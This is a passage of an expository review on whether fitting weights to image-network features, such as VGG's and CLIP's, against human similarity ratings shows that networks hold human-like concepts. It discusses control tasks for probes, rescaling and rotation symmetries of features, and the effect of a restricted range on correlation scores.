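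However, people influenced more than the weights. Iordan and colleagues chose properties that earlier research had already linked to similarity judgments, and they picked the animals at each end of every line. The experiment shows that a general embedding contains usable information about these properties, but not that anything in the embedding identifies them as the ones that matter.

*Similarity Judgment Within and Across Categories* (Richie and Bhatia, 2021) made a much broader comparison. It collected similarity ratings for word pairs within eight categories, including birds, fruit, furniture and vehicles, and tested nine kinds of word representation with seven ways of computing similarity. For every representation and similarity measure, learning separate weights for each category gave substantially better predictions than any unweighted method. The need for reweighting is therefore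 not limited to image classifiers or the inner product. Among the unweighted methods, representations built from free associations (the words that people say first when they hear another word) often did better than those built from text, but they also improved with category-specific weights.

### How far the comparison with attention goes

The obvious objection to treating these weights as attention is that people attend to only a few properties, which they choose based on the context before giving any answers. Peterson and colleagues fitted 4,096 weights to the answers afterward. With that many adjustable weights, the "attention" could just be curve fitting.

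Part of this objection applies equally to psychology. Nosofsky couldn't observe attention directly either, and estimated his weights from people's responses. But his items varied on two dimensions and the weights had to add up to 1, so there was only one attention weight to estimate. He could also work out which weights would have worked best for each sorting task, and he found some support for the idea that people distribute their attention in roughly that way. This tests an attention account because the weights can be predicted from the task.

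Jha and colleagues' result doesn't fully answer the complaint about the number of weights. Six is a plausible number of dimensions for a person to attend to, but each one is a weighted sum of 4,096 features, so the layer has 24,576 weights, six times as many as Peterson and colleagues fitted. Iordan and colleagues come closer with twelve weights, although people had to choose the twelve properties first.

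The complaint about where the weights come from is more serious. If a person comparing fruits attends to what varies among fruits, we should be able to work out at least some of the weights from the photographs, without asking anyone how similar they are. In a relevant comparison, Jha and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce VGG's features to 64 dimensions. They then learned weights for those dimensions from the human ratings. The R² for animals was 0.47, compared with 0.64 when the ratings also determined the dimensions. For the "various" set, it was 0.31 compared with 0.50. The method did slightly better only for vegetables.

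People therefore often don't care about the directions in which VGG's features vary most. This counts against the simplest version of the attention account, in which people attend to whatever varies within the set. It is compatible with Tversky's version, because a property can be very useful for sorting animals into groups and still account for little of the variation in a network's features. But then the useful properties can't be identified from the photographs and the network alone, and that information has to come from the human ratings.

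Another way to test the account is to learn the weights from a different task. Zemla and Castro did this in *Fine-tuning Semantic Vectors With Semantic Fluency Data* (2025), using lists from 63 people who had named as many members of a category as they could in thirty seconds. People tend to name similar things in a row, such as lion, tiger and cat, so the order of a list contains information about similarity. For each of 27 categories, Zemla and Castro learned the weights for word2vec's 300 dimensions that best predicted which item came next. The weights reflected the categories well enough that, given a list from someone whose data had been left out, the best version of the model picked the right category 40.5% of the time, compared with less than 4% for guessing.

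If the weights captured a general habit of attending to certain properties of, say, vegetables, they should also help predict how similar people find two vegetables. Zemla and Castro tried this on Richie and Bhatia's ratings and found no convincing improvement. The weights helped a little for some categories, such as fruit, but made the predictions much worse for vegetables. This suggests that weights fitted to one kind of answer may be specific to that task, even within one category. It doesn't refute the attention account, because listing and rating are different activities, and the order of a list also depends on how common the words are and when people decide to move on to a new group.

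Peterson and colleagues had more success when they changed the task. They used weights from the similarity ratings to sort new photographs into groups, and people learned these groups more easily than groups based on similarity computed without the weights. So some of what the weights capture is useful beyond predicting the ratings. But the weights still came from similarity ratings, and the attention account would have much stronger support if researchers could predict them from the context alone.

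## The view that fitting supplies what the network lacks

If the right weights can only come from human ratings, then the ratings add something the network didn't have. On this view, VGG provides 4,096 measurements of each photograph, but the concept comes from people, who know which measurements matter.

The strongest version of the argument starts with the pixels. VGG computes all its features from the pixels, so the pixels contain all the information in the features. Nobody would say that a list of pixel values has the concept of a mammal, even though VGG followed by a simple classifier can extract "mammal" from it. So being able to extract a concept from a representation is not enough to show that the representation has the concept. It also matters how much work the extraction takes, and whether the network or the researcher does that work.

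A network may make no use of information that is easy to extract from it. A weighted sum of VGG's features might separate mammals from reptiles even if that division had no effect on the labels VGG produces, in which case the category comes from the researcher.

If the strongest form of this view is right, and most of the structure comes from the ratings, fitting should work nearly as well with poor features as with good ones.

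### Control tasks

Researchers who study language models have the same problem. To find out whether a model represents parts of speech, they train a small program called a probe to predict each word's part of speech from the model's features. A high score could mean the features represent parts of speech or that the probe learned the task from its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that a flexible enough probe, given enough examples, can learn any task from features that preserve all the input.

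Hewitt and Liang's solution was to give the probe a second task unrelated to grammar. They assigned each word one of 45 tags at random and used the same tag wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. The probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's score on the grammar task minus its score on the random one. The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

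| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags nearly as well, and even the linear probe memorised many of them. The 1,000-unit probe's 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

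Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored higher only because it makes individual words easier to recognise. For the same reason, a small difference in R² between two reweighted networks doesn't show which one represents animals more as people do.

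A high score on random tags is hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.5% on them. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective of the methods compared, although another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a random task. The features may help too, because the probe has to recognise each word from them. A score near zero is clearer, because it means the probe and the features together could not learn the random task.

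### Applying the test to 4,096 weights

Reweighting is a kind of probe, and it fits many weights relative to the amount of data. With 4,096 unrelated predictors, ordinary regression would explain about 69% of the variation in about 5,950 ratings by chance (4,096 divided by 5,950). The penalty on large weights reduces this overfitting, but only the scores on held-out pairs count as evidence.

A method can do well even on held-out pairs by memorising individual photographs. If it stored a separate position for each of the 120 photographs, it could learn from the fitted pairs that photograph 17 belongs near photographs 40 and 85, and then correctly predict that 40 and 85 are similar, without using anything the photographs show.

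One of the shuffles in the 2016 study tests this view. Peterson and colleagues gave each photograph the features of another, chosen at random, and kept the same replacement in every pair. Each photograph still had its own distinctive features and the ratings still had their clusters, so a method that memorised photographs could have done well. In a second control they scrambled the order of the features separately for each photograph, and in a third they did both. R² on held-out pairs was below 0.01 in all three controls.

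One weight per feature can't memorise the photographs well enough to predict new pairs, but a full linear transform probably could. With 4,096 numbers for each photograph and only 120 photographs, it can move each one to practically any position, whatever the features mean. It could therefore do well on held-out pairs even with swapped features, which is a good reason to test such transforms on held-out images, as Jha and colleagues did.

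The shuffles show that the weights depend on something real in the photographs, but it may have little to do with concepts. For example, if most of the marine animals were photographed against blue water, a large weight on a feature for blue would help predict held-out pairs, and shuffling would remove that benefit too.

Peterson and colleagues also tried two older, hand-designed kinds of image feature, HOG and SIFT. HOG records the directions of edges, and SIFT describes small distinctive patches. On the animal photographs, these features had a raw R² of 0.008, and reweighting raised it only to 0.09. The 0.09 is labelled SIFT alone, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable. In the same study, reweighting raised VGG's R² from 0.43 to 0.84.

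This is strong evidence against the prediction that fitting works nearly as well with poor features. Fitting edges and patches to human ratings helped very little. The result doesn't rule out a role for other simple clues, such as colour and background. A better comparison would use an untrained network with the same design as VGG, because it would have just as many features, produced by the same sequence of operations.

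### Trained and untrained networks

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, using brain activity instead of similarity ratings. They scanned 24 people looking at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. They measured how differently each pair of pictures activated the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, and compared these differences with those in nine image classifiers. They also tested a copy of each classifier with random values in place of its learned weights.

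Their fitting differed somewhat from Peterson and colleagues'. They reduced each layer to the 100 directions in which its responses to about 3,000 other photographs varied most. They then learned a non-negative weight for each direction from the brain data and tested the weights on pictures and people left out of the fitting. The table gives the average share of explainable variation, based on rank order, that the networks accounted for.

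| | Without fitted weights | With fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Trained networks | 0.19 | 0.48 |

Training alone increased the score by 57%, and fitting alone increased it by 73%. Networks that were both trained and fitted scored 0.48, compared with the roughly 0.28 they would have scored if the two gains simply added up. Training therefore gave the networks features that fitting could use and that random networks mostly lacked, so the larger gain from fitting alone does not by itself show that brain data contribute more than a million labelled photographs do.

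Storrs and colleagues report that fitting raised the trained networks' score by 124%. This matches a starting score of about 0.21, which they give in one place, but elsewhere they give 0.19, which would make the gain about 150%. Some of the gain did not depend on the brain data, since keeping the 100 main directions and weighting them equally raised the trained networks' correlation with that data by about a quarter. The scores "without fitted weights" also benefited somewhat from the brain data, which determined how much each layer counted.

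Fitting also removed most of the differences between the trained networks. Before fitting, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than the variation between people, but afterward none did, even though the networks ranged from 8 to 201 layers. This supports the view that fitting adds structure, because a good fitted score is little evidence of which network was more like the brain to begin with. However, fitting widened the gap between trained and untrained networks from 0.07 to 0.27.

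Another result counts more strongly against the view that fitting merely reveals a network's own organisation. Storrs and colleagues fitted the same networks to the primary visual cortex, which responds to simpler properties such as edges. The two regions respond to the pictures very differently. One person's pattern in one region had an average correlation of only 0.16 with the group's pattern in the other, compared with 0.38 within the same region. Yet with different weights, the same networks matched both regions well. The networks can't have been organised like both regions beforehand, so at least some of the organisation in the fitted versions came from the brain data.

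Storrs and colleagues describe fitting as a way to measure how far a network has "the right features in the wrong proportions". Both sides could accept that description, but they disagree about whether the proportions are part of the concept. A network with the wrong proportions lacks part of the concept "animal" if having that concept includes treating the difference between animals and objects as a major one, but not if it only requires being able to tell animals from objects.

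Training may also have done little to teach the networks the human proportions. Twenty of the 62 pictures showed human faces, but the ImageNet categories used in training don't include "person" or "face". These figures also describe brain activity, so they can't be applied to similarity judgments, which the inferior temporal cortex only partly explains.

### Category labels that outperform the networks

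If people compare pictures mainly by category, a list of category labels should predict their judgments well. The networks should predict them about as well if they contain the same categories and only weight them differently. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, tested this with 92 pictures of people, animals, natural objects and man-made objects on a plain grey background. Sixteen people spent an hour arranging the pictures on a screen by similarity.

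Fifteen other people wrote down categories for each picture, such as "face" or "animal", and visible features, such as "eye" or "red". Another fourteen people judged which labels applied to which pictures. After merging labels that nearly always went together, Jozwik and colleagues had 114 dimensions for categories and 120 for visible features. They compared these labels with every layer of AlexNet and VGG. They fitted non-negative weights to both the labels and the network features, and tested the weights on pictures left out of the fitting.

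The category labels predicted the judgments better than any layer of either network, and came close to the reliability ceiling. Only the narrow categories, such as "great dane", failed to predict the judgments. Adding the labels to the network features improved the predictions, but adding network features to the full set of labels didn't, and sometimes made them worse. Jozwik and colleagues conclude that the networks seem to lack information that the labels provide.

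In VGG, reweighting didn't significantly improve the layer just before the category scores, the one Peterson and colleagues used. Besides the use of new pictures in the test, Jozwik and colleagues suggest that the plain backgrounds and wide range of categories may have made the task harder. There was also less data to learn from, since each round of fitting used 84 pictures, which make 3,486 pairs, fewer than the 4,096 weights in that layer.

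The labels had a considerable advantage because people wrote them, and fifteen of the sixteen people who arranged the pictures said they did so by category. In effect, one group's categories predicted how another group would sort the same pictures. A network working from pixels could predict the arrangements less well than the labels and still have learned a good deal about those categories.

There is also a mathematical reason why reweighting can miss a category that a network contains. Suppose one feature responds to fur and another to feathers. A monkey is (1, 0), a parrot is (0, 1) and a lamp is (0, 0). Adding the two features gives 1 for both animals and 0 for the lamp, so a simple rule can pick out the animals. Jozwik and colleagues, however, weighted the squared difference on each feature separately. With weights w₁ and w₂, the distances are:

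| Pair | Distance with separate weights | Distance on the sum of the features |
|---|---|---|
| monkey, parrot | w₁ + w₂ | 0 |
| monkey, lamp | w₁ | 1 |
| parrot, lamp | w₂ | 1 |

No choice of non-negative weights can make the monkey closer to the parrot than to the lamp. The category is easy to read from the features, but it depends on a combination of them, and reweighting can't combine features. The advantage of the category labels therefore shows that the human categories don't match individual network features very well, but the network could still represent those categories. Testing this requires a method that can also mix features.

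### Concepts that fitting does not recover

The full linear transforms that Muttenthaler and colleagues learned from odd-one-out choices in 2022 can mix features in this way. They also used far more data, learning the transforms from about 433,000 choices and testing them on about 54,000 choices among held-out images. If human data could supply whatever a network lacked, this much data should have brought every network to about the same level.

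Fitting did not bring the networks to the same level of agreement with people. The transform raised VGG-16 from 52.1% agreement to 55.9%, and the largest version of CLIP's vision transformer, which learned by matching pictures with text, from 46.7% to 60.6%. The human data and the fitting method were the same, so the difference after fitting has to come from the networks' features. Even the best networks reached only 60 to 61.5%, below the ceiling of about 67%.

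Muttenthaler and colleagues used a statistical model called VICE to find out which concepts the networks were missing. VICE describes each object by its values on 45 dimensions inferred from people's choices. Many of these dimensions are easy to name, such as food, animals or vehicles. The researchers kept only the trials on which VICE predicted the human answer, so that a perfect score was possible. They then sorted these trials by the dimension that best explained why two of the objects belonged together.

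They found that concepts related to food and animals were easy to recover from the networks. Sports-related and royal objects were much harder, especially for networks trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on pictures and text did far better on both, and so did ViT-G/14, a classifier trained on about three billion images. But on a few dimensions, such as outdoor objects and powdery things, these networks matched people less well than the ImageNet networks did.

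Muttenthaler and colleagues also used regression to predict each object's value on each VICE dimension from a network's features. For most networks, the R² was above 0.7 on the dimensions that matter most to people's choices and generally lower on the less important ones.

The networks trained on ImageNet probably did poorly because their training gave them too little of the relevant information in a form that a linear transform could use. People may also rely on some dimensions less often, leaving the transform fewer examples to learn from, but this can't fully explain the results. VICE numbers its dimensions by importance, and the royal dimension is seventh, ahead of vehicles at tenth. The networks trained on pictures and text were also fitted to the same human choices, and they recovered royal and sports-related objects much better.

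For sport and royalty, the networks therefore probably do lack something, but fitting didn't supply it. A crown, a throne and a sceptre are connected mostly by their role in human society, which pictures alone may not reveal. For food and animals, the linear transform worked well on images not used in the fitting. A linear transform can only use information already in the features, so this result is hard to explain if the concepts came entirely from the human choices. Those choices were still needed to pick out the relevant directions in the features.

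### Whether the networks use these dimensions

None of these results shows that a network relies on the human dimensions when it performs its own task. Peterson and colleagues came closest to testing this with their 2016 animal classifier, whose score fell from 0.94 to 0.89 when it used the reweighted features. At first sight, this suggests that VGG and people rely on different things.

However, the experiment didn't change anything inside VGG. Peterson and colleagues trained a new classifier on each version of the features, and a new classifier can undo most reweighting. Suppose it multiplies feature k by v_k when it computes the score for "tiger". If the human weights have halved that feature, the new classifier can use 2v_k and get the same result. It can't do this for a feature whose weight is zero, so the drop probably reflects discarded features, although limited training data may also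 have made the rescaled ones harder to use. (Both scores are R² values, so they don't mean that the classifier identified 94% and 89% of the animals.)

It makes sense that weights learned from similarity ratings would discard some useful features. The nineteen animals included a cougar, a leopard, a lion and a tiger, and people in the similarity study had put wild cats in a single cluster. Features that separate a leopard from a cougar do little to predict such ratings, but a classifier needs them. Peterson and colleagues wonder whether a more flexible system, one that can group the same animals in several sensible ways, necessarily does worse at assigning single labels. The result shows that judging similarity and assigning labels require different information, but not whether VGG uses a dimension like "mammal" when it assigns a label.

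A direct test would leave VGG's own final layer in place and change the features that feed into it. A natural choice would be to change them along Jha and colleagues' most important animal dimension, which runs from non-mammals to mammals. A researcher could shift the features of a bear photograph towards the non-mammal end and see whether the scores for all mammal labels fell. Shifts of the same size in random directions would be the control, since almost any change to the features will alter some scores.

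In the final layer, if v_c is the list of weights for label c and m is the direction of the shift, moving the features by an amount a changes the score for that label by a(v_c · m). The researcher could calculate this change for all thousand labels and check whether the mammal labels stood out. They might well stand out, since many of ImageNet's categories are dogs and other mammals. But a shift towards "mammal" might simply raise the features for fur, ears and four legs, each of which supports many of the same labels. To show that VGG uses "mammal" as a separate concept, the researcher would also have to hold those narrower features fixed and find that the shift still had an effect.

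## The view that raw similarity is the wrong test

On a third reading, a low raw score may reveal little about which concepts a network has. VGG's final layer applies its own weights to the features before it scores a label, so two networks can label every photograph identically and still have very different raw similarities. The two previous readings both depend on the assumption that a low raw score reflects something about the network, either a different emphasis or a missing structure.

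### Changing the scale of a feature

Suppose we multiply feature k by c in every image and divide the next layer's weights on that feature by c. The term v_k f_k in each label's score becomes (v_k / c)(c f_k), so the output stays the same. But the feature's contribution to the raw similarity of images i and j changes from f_ik f_jk to c² f_ik f_jk, which is a hundred times as large if c is 10.

This change is possible inside an ordinary network. VGG's hidden units are rectified, meaning each outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying every term in the sum by a positive number c therefore multiplies the output by c.

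In the earlier chair and table example, matching the human ratings required a weight of 3 on shape and 1 on material. A second network could have a shape feature √3 times as large, with the next layer's weights on it √3 times smaller. It would name furniture exactly as the first network does, but its raw R² would be 1 instead of 0.57. The same rescaling works for any set of positive weights, so every VGG with positively reweighted features has an equivalent network whose raw features give the same similarities. On this view, reweighting only selects one of many equivalent versions of the network, so it neither uncovers a concept nor adds one.

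Using the cosine doesn't solve the problem. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple recommendation models, which learn a list of numbers for each user and each item and multiply the two lists to predict what a user will like. One common way of training these models doesn't fix the scale of each dimension. In the largest version of the model, one permissible choice of scale makes the cosine between any two different items zero without changing the recommendations.

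For their six-set scores, Peterson and colleagues divided each feature by its standard deviation, which cancels any earlier change in its scale and so answers part of this objection. But giving every feature the same variance is also a choice, and the way VGG labels photographs gives no reason to prefer it. Standardising also can't cancel changes that mix features.

### Changing the axes

Attarian and colleagues argue that the features are arbitrary. A classifier's final layer only takes weighted sums, so it would work equally well with rotated features if its weights were rotated to match. They therefore question whether it makes sense to attach psychological weights to VGG's particular 4,096 axes.

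Rotating the chair and table features by 45 degrees shows what can go wrong. The new features are (shape + material)/√2 and (material − shape)/√2. The wooden chair becomes (√2, 0), the wooden table (0, √2) and the metal chair (0, −√2).

| Pair | First product | Second product | Raw similarity | Human value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wooden chair, metal chair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| wooden chair, wooden table | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
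| metal chair, wooden table | 0 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Rotation preserves inner products, so the raw similarities are unchanged, but reweighting no longer improves the fit. Both products are zero for the first two pairs, so no choice of weights can give those pairs different predicted similarities, and the best possible R² stays at 0.57.

A full linear transform still can. With u and v as the two new features, the formula

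s_ij = 2u_i u_j + 2v_i v_j − u_i v_j − v_i u_j

gives 2, −2 and −4. Its last two terms multiply different features. As in the earlier example of fur and feathers, reweighting fails here only because the relevant properties lie between the network's axes.

Rescaling and rotation are special cases of multiplying each image's features by an invertible matrix A and the final layer's weights by its inverse. Any such change keeps the labels the same, but the similarity matrix becomes FAᵀAFᵀ instead of FFᵀ. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) give an extreme example in *Not all solutions are created equal*. They trained a network with one hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its hidden values for 1,024 images until a plot of them looked like two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

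### Similarity among birds

Attarian and colleagues used their 208 bird photographs to measure how much less closely networks match human judgments when each feature can only be weighted separately. In some trials, people chose which of two birds was more like a third, the query. In others, they chose the two birds most like the query from a group of eight. Each trial of the second kind gives twelve comparisons, because each chosen bird is judged more like the query than the six others. The full dataset has 112,784 comparisons.

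Their model calculates the query's similarity to each of the two candidates, a and b, and turns the difference into a probability:

P(choose a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_qa − s_qb))

They fitted several kinds of matrix to about four fifths of the comparisons and tested them on the rest.

| Similarity | Accuracy on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| Raw VGG features | 67.8% |
| One weight per feature (Peterson and colleagues' method) | 78.0% |
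| Unconstrained matrix | up to 90.3% |

Mixing features more than doubled the gain from separate weights. Keeping only 2,048 dimensions worked as well as keeping all 4,096.

The 90.3% accuracy is probably too high. At full size, the unconstrained matrix has about 185 weights for every comparison used in fitting, more than enough to memorise the photographs. The twelve comparisons from a single trial also overlap heavily, and Attarian and colleagues do not mention keeping them together when they divided the data. Accuracy fell on new photographs, but the methods ranked in the same order, so the advantage of mixing features doesn't come entirely from memorising individual birds.

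An unconstrained matrix also allows the similarity of i to j to differ from that of j to i, which raw similarity can't do because f_i · f_j equals f_j · f_i. Attarian and colleagues suggest that people might find North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea, because they think of leadership in the first comparison and size in the second. Tversky described such asymmetries in 1977. In the bird data, the unconstrained matrix predicted choices better than a symmetric one that could also mix features, and Attarian and colleagues attribute the improvement to asymmetry.

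However, that comparison changes two things at once. The symmetric matrix has the form VᵀV, which also prevents any direction in the features from counting against similarity. The unconstrained matrix removes both limits, so some of the improvement may come from negative weights rather than asymmetry. Testing a symmetric matrix that allows negative weights would separate the two explanations.

### How much of a representation each feature takes up

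The argument so far shows only that equivalent networks with different similarities could exist. Training might still reliably produce networks in which the important features contribute most to similarity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to report several independent features of the same input.

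In the simplest experiment in *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to output two features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The trained networks output both perfectly on new inputs, and the final layer decoded both in the same way. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one explained only about 5%.

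Raw similarity exaggerates this gap. If each feature lies along its own direction, its contribution to the inner product is proportional to its variance, and the variance it causes across pairs is proportional to the square of its variance. A tenfold difference in variance between two features therefore becomes roughly a hundredfold difference in the variance they cause in the similarity matrix. Someone looking only at raw similarities could easily conclude that the network doesn't represent the hard feature.

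The network does use the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the hidden values along that feature's direction, they could reverse the network's answer about it without affecting the answer about the easy feature. Shifting the values along the easy feature's direction likewise changed only the answer about the easy feature. A similar intervention would help show whether VGG uses "mammal".

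Standardising wouldn't correct the imbalance, because most of the hidden units respond to the easy feature. Even units that carry information about the hard feature tend to vary more with the easy one.

Easy features take up more variance than hard ones partly because networks learn them first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in many ways, which can spread it across several patterns of activity. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. ImageNet has far more breeds of dog than kinds of furniture, so features for furniture might take up less of VGG's representation even if VGG recognises furniture well.

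In another experiment, closer to the problem with broad categories, they trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to answer several questions about English sentences. Near the output, the identity of a noun accounted for much more variance than broader facts about it, such as whether it was singular or plural. VGG is trained only on narrow labels, so a broad division such as mammals against reptiles might well account for little variance. That would fit the missing divisions in the map of VGG's raw similarities.

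The pattern has exceptions. ResNets, which have residual connections (links that let information skip layers), favoured shape, even though they learned it most slowly. Image networks without these connections gave the most variance to colour, the easiest feature. VGG has no residual connections, so the colour result is the closer guide to its behaviour. In the networks trained on binary digits, one common training method, combined with randomly switching off units, produced a slight preference for the hard feature. A feature's share of the variance is therefore a poor measure of its importance, and the direction of the error isn't always predictable.

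### Why the axes and scales may not be arbitrary

The rotated metal chair has a value of −√2, which a rectified unit could never output. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that the only linear changes that can pass through a layer of rectified units and leave the network equivalent are reordering the units and multiplying them by positive numbers. Attarian and colleagues' rotation is possible, but only as an extra step between the rectified units and the final layer. VGG could not have learned the rotated features in the layer of rectified units.

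Godfrey and colleagues also found signs that rectified units give the axes some meaning. They counted the units in a ResNet-50 that responded to a recognisable concept, and the number fell when they rotated the features. The number did not fall in a version without rectification at the point they measured, although that version had far fewer such units before rotation.

This justifies Peterson and colleagues' restriction to one weight per feature better than simplicity or a lack of data does. Reordering the units does not change an inner product, and rescaling them by positive factors is equivalent to reweighting the features with positive weights. Such reweighting therefore covers every change to the similarities that a rectified layer allows while the network's behaviour stays fixed.

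Human concepts need not follow those axes, though. Attarian and colleagues' results give a hint that they don't. When they re-expressed VGG's features along their principal components and gave each of the 4,096 components one non-negative weight, the predictions were slightly better than with weights on VGG's original features. If the original axes were especially close to the properties people use, one would expect them to do better. (The original-axis version allowed negative weights, so the comparison isn't clean.)

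Separately trained networks don't fully share their axes either. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one small image classifier to the later layers of another trained from different random starting values. With a full linear map at the join, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When the join could only reorder and rescale features, the combined network stayed within 10% of their accuracy at all but one layer, but it lost noticeably more accuracy than with the full map. People's concepts can't line up with the individual features of both networks if the two sets of features differ by more than order and scale.

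Training can also settle the scales. Many training methods penalise large weights, and Braun and colleagues show that resistance to small random errors in the weights has a similar effect in simple linear networks. The most resistant networks minimise the total squared size of the hidden features and the outgoing weights. For one feature of typical size a, with outgoing weights of size b, rescaling by c makes this total

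c²a² + b²/c²

which is smallest when c² = b/a. The feature's squared size is then ab, a product that no rescaling can change. In such a network, a feature counts in raw similarity roughly in proportion to its influence on the output, so raw similarity does reflect what the network does. Standardising would discard that information.

But the network assigns labels, and ImageNet's labels don't indicate that a squirrel is closer to a mouse than to a lizard. If a linear network of this kind fitted a set of unrelated labels perfectly, all pairs of photographs with different labels would be equally similar. VGG isn't linear, and its raw similarities clearly have more structure than that. Still, the theory gives little reason to expect raw similarity to reflect the broad divisions people make, even when training fixes every scale.

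CLIP's training compares pictures and text by cosine, after setting every list of features to length one. Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that this removes the freedom to rescale features that Steck and colleagues described, because stretching one feature would give some items a length other than one. The proof overlooks a few special arrangements of items, but the argument is sound for a large and varied set. Setting the lengths after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scales have already affected the angles. Yet before fitting, the largest version of CLIP's vision transformer matched human odd-one-out choices less well than VGG-16 did. If that score came from the features CLIP normalises, a raw similarity can be well defined without being human-like.

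### Uses that depend on raw similarity

Raw similarity matters for some purposes. An image search that returns a photograph's nearest neighbours uses the features directly, without the final layer that would compensate for a change of scale. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied invertible transformations to the last hidden layer of a small image classifier and adjusted the final layer to match. When the largest stretch was twenty times the smallest, about 37% of the images had a different nearest neighbour, although every predicted label stayed the same. Networks that assign the same labels can therefore return different search results, and a low raw score is a defect in a tool that people expect to find similar animals.

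Raw similarity can also affect what a system learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their networks' features, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A feature with large values needs only a small weight to affect the output, so a learning method that starts with small weights or penalises large ones will tend to favour it. The effect should be greatest with few examples, when the data do little to correct this bias. A network shown a few mammals and a few reptiles might separate them by colour or background if those were more prominent in its features, even though "mammal" was also readable from them.

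### How much a full linear transform lets through

If neither the axes nor the scales of a network's features matter, the natural test is whether some linear transform of those features can match human similarity judgments. This test needs held-out images and an untrained network for comparison, because with only a few hundred photographs almost any network would pass. As long as no photograph's features are a weighted sum of the others', any similarity matrix, even one filled with random ratings, equals FWFᵀ for some matrix W.

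Braun and colleagues identify another problem with flexible linear tests. They used regression to predict the hidden features of one linear network from those of another. How well this worked depended mainly on how much irrelevant information the first network's features retained, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. On such a test, a network that keeps nearly everything about an image could match people better than one that discards what people ignore.

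Cain suggests whitening the features instead of fitting a transform. Whitening rescales the features so that every direction has the same variance, which makes the similarities independent of the original scales and axes. However, Lampinen and colleagues point out that ignoring variance also introduces a bias. In their network with two outputs, all but two directions in the last hidden layer were irrelevant to its behaviour, so a measure that treated all directions equally would consist mostly of noise. Whitening also fails on a small set of images. If we whitened VGG's 4,096 features using only the 120 photographs in one of Peterson and colleagues' sets, every pair would generally be equally similar.

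## Whether the poor fit is special to single domains

In the 2018 scores, VGG's raw similarities did about as well on single domains, on average, as on a set that mixed them. The raw R² was 0.37 on the mixed "various" set and averaged 0.36 over the five single-domain sets. Animals and automobiles scored well above the mixed set, and fruits, vegetables and furniture scored below it. This doesn't fit the attention account. If VGG's raw similarities fail within a domain because they include features that are irrelevant there, they should do better on pictures from many domains at once.

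These scores are comparable only if the sets are equally hard to predict, which depends on how much the similarities vary within each set and how consistently people rate them.

### How a narrow range lowers a score

Height predicts weight fairly well among adults in general but very little among those between 170 and 175 cm tall, even though each person's weight is still about as far from the trend line. Statisticians call this restricted range, and it affects similarity scores in the same way.

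Suppose that in a wide set of images the human ratings follow a straight line in the network's similarities, plus some error, with a correlation of r. If we set the total variance of the ratings to 1, the line accounts for r² of it and the errors for 1 − r². Now take a narrower set with the same line and the same errors, in which the network's similarities have only u times the spread. The line's share shrinks to r²u², while the errors stay at 1 − r². The new correlation is therefore

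r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.5, r' is 0.55. R² falls from 0.64 to 0.31, even though the network's prediction errors stay the same size.

Similarities should usually vary less within a single domain than across a mixed set, because the least similar pairs (such as a dog and a sofa) drop out. We should therefore expect lower scores within a domain even from a network that handles both kinds of comparison equally well. Furniture fits this expectation, since its similarities would need 63% of the mixed set's spread to bring the R² down from 0.37 to 0.19, which is quite plausible. Animals don't fit it, because their similarities would need about one and a half times the mixed set's spread to reach 0.58. Unless the mixed ratings are much noisier, VGG's errors seem to be larger on the mixed set than on the animals.

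The formula assumes that the same line holds in both sets, but raters may use the scale differently in each. Someone who sees only fruit may stretch the scale and rate the similarity of a lemon and a strawberry as 1, although the same pair might get a 5 in a set that also contained lorries. To the extent that raters do this, the formula overstates the loss.

A network can also score well on a mixed set while failing completely within each domain. Suppose a set has 120 pictures, twenty from each of six domains, and people rate pairs from the same domain at 8 on average and all other pairs at 2, with a standard deviation of 1.5 around each average. A network that recognised only the domain would have an R² of 0.68 on the whole set and 0 within every domain. To distinguish this network from one that scores lower within domains only because the ratings there span a narrower range, we would need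 to know the size of its errors in points on the rating scale, but studies in this field mostly report correlations.

### How far people agree about each set

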